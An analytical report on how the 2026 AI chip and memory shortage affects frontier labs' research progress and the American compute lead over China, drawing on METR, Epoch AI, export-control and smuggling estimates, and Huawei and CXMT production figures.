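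Epoch AI also found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics. These fields are especially well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically, and labs have put a lot of effort into them. Progress there almost certainly sped up during the shortage. There is much less evidence about work that depends on judgment, which a lab short of chips might neglect because it is harder to train models to do it.

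### Do better methods need more chips?

Better methods cannot fully replace hardware if researchers need hardware to find them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around this idea. The time horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the quality of the methods. Methods improve through experiments, and experiments also need computing. Over time, in their model:

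growth of methods = constant × growth of computing for experiments

A hardware slowdown therefore hurts progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. If the growth rate of a lab's research computing halves, so does the growth rate of its time horizon. Under the paper's estimates, doubling the computing for training alone lengthens the horizon by about 37%. Doubling the computing for both training and experiments lengthens it by about 85%, once the experiments have yielded their improvements.

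To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing. A single relationship between computing and time horizon explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, or 95% after an adjustment for how much data each model had seen. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, and the comparison did not test the link between experiments and better methods.

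They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which implied slower growth from about 2028. AI that can do a one-month task with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. If the leveling off in the test was real, both delays would be longer.

The theory fits the past year poorly. It implies that the growth of time horizons can speed up only if the growth of computing does. The growth rate of time horizons has roughly doubled, so a lab that used to quadruple its research computing every year should have been increasing it 16-fold. But OpenAI's total computing only quadrupled in 2025, and the share for research fell. Something other than the amount of hardware must have sped up progress, possibly reinforcement learning or AI that does part of the research itself.

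Whitfill and colleagues left AI researchers out on purpose. Their main model assumes that computing, not labor, limits research, and they say it stops applying if AI research starts to feed on itself. In an appendix they add human researchers, using an estimate that gives labor about twice the weight of computing:

research input = computing^0.33 × labor^0.67

With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing then reduces progress by about 45% instead of 50%. Labor can grow much faster if AI supplies it. If AI agents multiplied a lab's research labor by eight and its chips stayed the same, research input would quadruple under this formula. But if every new idea needed a fixed number of chips to test, and researchers already had more ideas than they could test, research input would not rise.

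Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code each day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that this implies coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's productivity, though some of his colleagues disagree. One objection is that producing code faster lets people test more ideas but doesn't improve the ideas. Running more tests and agents also takes more chips, and the agents use the same hardware that serves customers. Automating research could therefore make a chip shortage more harmful to a lab even as it speeds up the work.

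The most direct evidence comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing and internal models and let it interview staff. METR found that capabilities in October 2026 were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research, and it observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

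This is strong evidence that progress at Anthropic did not slow in absolute terms, even though it was paying a premium for chips. It is less useful for judging whether more chips would have made progress faster. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge how carefully METR ruled out hardware as a bottleneck.

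### Slower growth is not a halt

A shortage can leave a lab with less computing power than it planned, make its computing power grow more slowly, or stop the growth altogether. The table shows how many months each would set a lab back if it had planned to quadruple its computing power every year.

| What happens to the lab's computing | Behind after one year | Behind after three years |
|---|---|---|
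| Stays 20% below plan | 2 months | 2 months |
| Stays 50% below plan | 6 months | 6 months |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 4 months | 12 months |
| Stops growing | 12 months | 36 months |

These are delays in computing, and delays in capability could be shorter because methods keep improving. The 2026 shortage probably resembles the first two rows. The leading labs wanted more chips than they could get, but their capacity still grew about as fast as in earlier years, so the shortage may have delayed them by a few months. The third row would apply if the labs could no longer increase their share of the world's chips.

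Epoch AI does not expect a "wall" even then. If capital spending stayed level, labs would still get more and better chips every year, and they can train new models on the chips they already have.

METR's figures suggest that AI could still advance considerably despite a slowdown. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027. If slower growth in computing halved that pace, as Whitfill and colleagues' theory implies, models would get there in mid-2028, still earlier than the 2029 date Whitfill and colleagues expected without any slowdown. The 2027 and 2028 dates assume that the current trend continues on much longer tasks, which may not happen.

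### The missing comparison

Measuring how much the shortage has slowed a lab would require comparing its progress with what it would have achieved with more chips. Nobody has published such a comparison. Computing, staff, revenue and capabilities have all grown together for years, so researchers cannot use their trends to separate the effect of one from the others.

Comparisons between labs are not much better evidence. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 50% more computing power than Anthropic, yet in November 2026 the two companies' models led Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That suggests a lab can compete at the frontier with moderately less hardware. But the companies also differ in their researchers, data and choice of projects, and Anthropic has been narrowing the gap in computing power since the end of 2025.

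The labs' internal records would be more useful. They could show how long experiments wait for free chips, how many ideas researchers drop because testing them would take too much computing, and how much research capacity a lab gives up when customer demand jumps. Colossus 1 is a promising case because it gave Anthropic a lot of computing power quickly. If Anthropic's researchers ran many more experiments in the following months and found improvements faster, that would be good evidence that a shortage of chips had been slowing them down, although the better AI models they were using by then could also explain some of the speedup.

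For now, the best public proxy for how much scarce hardware slows AI labs is the price they pay for extra chips. Anthropic's $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity shows that it valued more computing highly, but the company has not said how much of that capacity went to research rather than to paying customers.

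## How shortages affect the American lead over China

A shortage that delays American labs by a few months can still widen their lead if it delays Chinese labs more. The effect depends on how far ahead the United States is now and on whether Chinese companies face the same shortages.

### How large the lead is

The United States accounts for 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 and China for about 10%, according to customs records. These records are a good guide because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also counts the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

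In May 2025, Epoch AI used a different method, adding up the performance of the GPU clusters it knew about. The United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15%. Both methods count chips by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia do not add to China's share.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, using satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the reported share of racks in use. The site should reach 141,000 in early 2028. Meta expects to have 3.7 million by then at Hyperion, which would be the largest American site, so Horinger would have 4% of Hyperion's capacity.

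The gap between the two countries' models is harder to measure. Fortune (2026) reports a comparison from Stanford University's AI Index that uses scores from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. If one model leads another by D points, its chance of winning is:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In ratings based on people's votes on chat answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023 and by 39 in March 2026. These gaps imply that people would have preferred the American model at least 85% of the time in 2023 but only 56% of the time in 2026. The votes mostly don't measure the ability to complete long tasks, where the think tank Brookings says American models keep a clear lead.

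Analysts can also measure the gap by how many months ago the best American model reached the best Chinese model's current score. Dan Wang's essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, 2026) gives six to nine months. Parekh puts the lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. Nine months is also the upper limit in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

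When progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months can grow in capability. When METR's time horizons doubled every seven months, a model six months behind the leader could do tasks about 55% as long as the leader's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it can do tasks only 31% as long.

### Why China makes so few AI chips

The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and the United States has restricted other tools for making advanced processors and memory since October 2022. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to print its finest patterns with older deep-ultraviolet machines. It exposes a layer several times to get details that EUV can print in one pass, and the extra exposures slow production and leave more room for error.

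Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process this decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as TSMC's N3.

Huawei has probably changed its designs to suit SMIC's lower yields. Its best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The new Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each. If, for illustration, SMIC's wafers had 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones. But the 950 can do only about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as the H100, which came out in 2022.

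Memory limits Huawei's output even more than processors do. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American export controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year with memory from several sources.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
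|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei intends the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data, so slow memory matters less than it does when the model generates its answer.

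Together, the 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, also expects Huawei to fall further behind, from 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on assumptions that favor Huawei.

CXMT is expanding quickly. It used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The rest of the industry already uses roughly 500,000. Epoch AI calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone by multiplying two gaps, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte:

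2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

CXMT's growth closes most of the memory gap by 2028, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei. Huawei does better in memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models, but would still produce only about 3% as much as Nvidia in 2028. Under Epoch's very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production in 2030, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

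Huawei's software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but even with Huawei's engineers on site it could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. More recently, the Chinese delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim discussed in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If those accelerators were as powerful as the average Huawei chip of 2026, the cluster was equivalent to about 29,000 H100s, about a seventh of what a lab would need to train a model like Grok 4 in 90 days.

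### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing capacity. If the highest figure were right, the American advantage would be about five to one instead of seven to one.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It collected allegations about chips leaving legal supply chains and adjusted them for false reports and for cases nobody had noticed. It also estimated how many sellers in China deal in smuggled chips and how much they sell. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and find a buyer, so the two totals should roughly agree, and their ranges do overlap substantially.

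Trade records provide separate evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s, or 1.8 million if they were all GB200s.

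Some of the evidence from Nanos and colleagues is weaker than it looks. China reports 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports in server exports to China, but China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Their price evidence is more convincing. They calculate that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000–450,000, which is about right for a server with eight Blackwell GPUs and far too much for most ordinary ones.

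They estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of it were Blackwell servers at $50,000 per GPU, it would include about 220,000 GPUs, with more than half the computing power of all the chips Huawei makes this year. Researchers have also found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026).

Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that American officials began mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. In November, the Commerce Department restricted the rentals and began requiring licenses for chip exports to five countries, most of them in Southeast Asia. Nvidia then reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers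 to four Southeast Asian countries. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how much difference enforcement could make. It compares the computing capacity installed in the United States with all the capacity available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

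| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows quickly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China may rent from American cloud companies | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict controls on rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Rhodium thinks the actual policy will probably be somewhere in between. An equal shortage in both countries would not change these ratios, so export policy could easily matter more to the American lead than shortages do.

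### China's advantage in electricity

China has several times as much generating capacity as the United States, according to Adamson, Khan and colleagues in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*. But its data centers use less electricity than American ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* puts their consumption in 2024 at 140 terawatt-hours, compared with 184–231 in the United States.

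Plentiful power makes inefficient chips more practical. Horinger uses about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent, roughly 2.5 times as much as a data center with GB200s. But even at that rate, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than two gigawatts, so electricity does not limit China's AI capacity. China's advantage in power would matter much more after 2028 if power became the main limit on American AI and Chinese factories were making far more chips by then.

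### Three predictions about the lead

Shortages could affect the American lead in several ways, and each would leave different signs in the data.

| Argument | What should happen to hardware | What should happen to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The richest buyers get the scarce parts, and they are American | The American share of new capacity rises | The American lead grows |
| The leader slows down, which gives followers time | American capacity grows more slowly relative to Chinese capacity | The American lead shrinks |
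| Buyers turn to Chinese memory and cheaper Chinese models | Chinese memory makers gain customers and expand | Chinese models gain users and revenue |

### Do the richest buyers win?

American companies can pay far more for scarce parts than Chinese companies can. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together plan to spend about 40 times that annual amount in 2026. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

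During the shortage, the five largest American hyperscalers increased their share of the world's AI computing capacity from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Money is only part of the explanation, because Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips at any price. Countries other than the United States and China are a fairer test of whether American buyers outbid everyone else. These countries received about 18% of the computing power added since 2022, but their share fell to about 12% in the first half of 2026 if China's stayed near 10%. That drop is consistent with American buyers outbidding them, although some of these countries also face export controls.

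Scarcity also makes export controls more useful to American companies. In 2025, the ban on HBM sales to China freed up memory that American chip designers badly wanted. In a glut, the same ban would have hurt Chinese companies without giving American ones anything they couldn't already buy.

### Does a shortage give China time?

China gains time only if the shortage affects it less. Suppose the United States has seven times China's capacity and both countries quadruple their capacity every year. China would reach today's American level in:

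ln(7) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 1.4 years

If a shortage slowed growth in both countries to 2.5-fold a year, China would need 2.1 years to reach America's current capacity. The ratio would still be seven to one, but China would be almost nine months further behind than if both countries' capacity kept quadrupling each year. If only American growth slowed to 2.5-fold and China's capacity kept quadrupling, the ratio would fall to 4.4 to one after one year, and China would catch up after about four years.

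The shortage seems to affect China too. Huawei is even shorter of HBM than Nvidia, which is reducing the memory on its 2027 flagship because of cost and limited supply. American companies' supply is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

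The evidence from AI models is less clear. The gap in Arena scores between American and Chinese models shrank greatly after 2023, which fits this argument, but most of that happened before memory became the main constraint. The gap then grew from 1.7% in February 2025, according to Stanford's previous AI Index, to 2.7% in March 2026, so it did not shrink during the first year of the memory shortage. This change is too small to prove much, since a single new model could reverse it.

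Chinese labs have other ways to catch up. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan described how DeepSeek and Moonshot AI redesigned the part of a model that processes earlier text, so that long tasks need much less computing and memory. Chinese labs also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Parekh reports that American labs moved in November to block this.

A moderate American shortage would not help China much, even if China had no shortage itself. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese competitor, but that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast. The second number is close to the square root of the first. If that relationship holds, an American lab that lost 20% of its computing power would still do research about 1.7 times as fast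 as its Chinese competitor.

### Does the shortage build up Chinese industry?

High memory prices give CXMT more money to build factories, even if Apple never buys from it. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030 and raise the share it uses for HBM from 9% to over 30%. Much of this expansion would probably happen even without a shortage, because China wants its own memory supply and Huawei cannot legally buy foreign HBM. Like its larger rivals, CXMT has to choose between making HBM and ordinary DRAM.

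The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China can build a lasting advantage without the best chips. Chinese labs release many models that anyone can download, and some need relatively little computing power to run. Factories that use these models generate data about real industrial work, which Chinese companies can use to improve their AI. Controls on training chips would do little to stop this process.

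*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Chinese analysts who think demand for affordable AI services could speed up the switch to domestic chips. Although a Chinese state newspaper has little reason to exaggerate the American lead, the article also relays a CNBC report that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen through 2027.

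Chinese companies' low revenue suggests that customers have not switched in large numbers, but it understates how much people use their models. If Chinese companies charged a fifth as much per token as OpenAI and Anthropic and earned a tenth as much revenue, they would be selling half as many tokens. Many users also run open models on their own hardware and pay the developer nothing.

The data so far best fit the first argument in the table, although export controls explain much of the American gain. There is little sign that the shortage has given China time to catch up at the frontier. The effect on Chinese industry could take years to appear and could be large even if the American lead in frontier models grows.

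### Is the memory shortage a threat to the lead?

CSIS warns that the memory shortage could undermine America's ability to build the computing capacity it needs to compete with China. For now, however, it expects the domestic economy to suffer most, through higher prices for electronics and unequal access to AI.

The warning about shortages is reasonable about how fast American capacity can grow but less convincing about competition with China, which has even less high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's wider economy is also more vulnerable. Epoch AI used records of what industries buy from one another to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

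Parrack considers the American advantage in computing power large enough for the United States to slow frontier research for safety reasons. CFR is more worried about losing that advantage through exports. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. According to Rhodium, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner, while continued sales would keep it dependent on American technology.

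Huang is probably right that controls encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and CXMT. But Epoch estimates that those suppliers will remain far behind through 2030, and selling China better chips in the meantime would reduce the American lead in return for an uncertain benefit later.

### Who loses in the United States

The five largest hyperscalers have 71% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 10%, which leaves roughly a fifth for everyone else. Smaller American companies, universities and public bodies usually rent capacity without long contracts, so they soon pay more when prices rise.

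In October 2025, when one-year contracts for an H100 typically cost $1.70 an hour, a university with a $100,000 grant could rent one for about 59,000 hours. At March 2026 prices of around $2.35 an hour, it could afford about 43,000 hours, 28% less. A lab that sells AI services can try to pass the increase on to customers, but a research group usually has to run fewer experiments.

Hardware has also become harder to buy. If memory made up 30% of a server's price and then tripled in cost, the server would cost 60% more. A city government or public laboratory with a budget for 16 servers could then buy only 10. CSIS notes that even governments are less able than large technology companies to absorb these costs, and legislatures often set government budgets long before the equipment arrives.

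Startups have more ways to adapt. They can use smaller models, pay a frontier lab for access or run an open Chinese model that needs less hardware. Researchers who need a lot of computing power can take jobs at the large labs. Wang says access to computing power already helps attract researchers from China to American companies, and it probably also draws people away from American universities.
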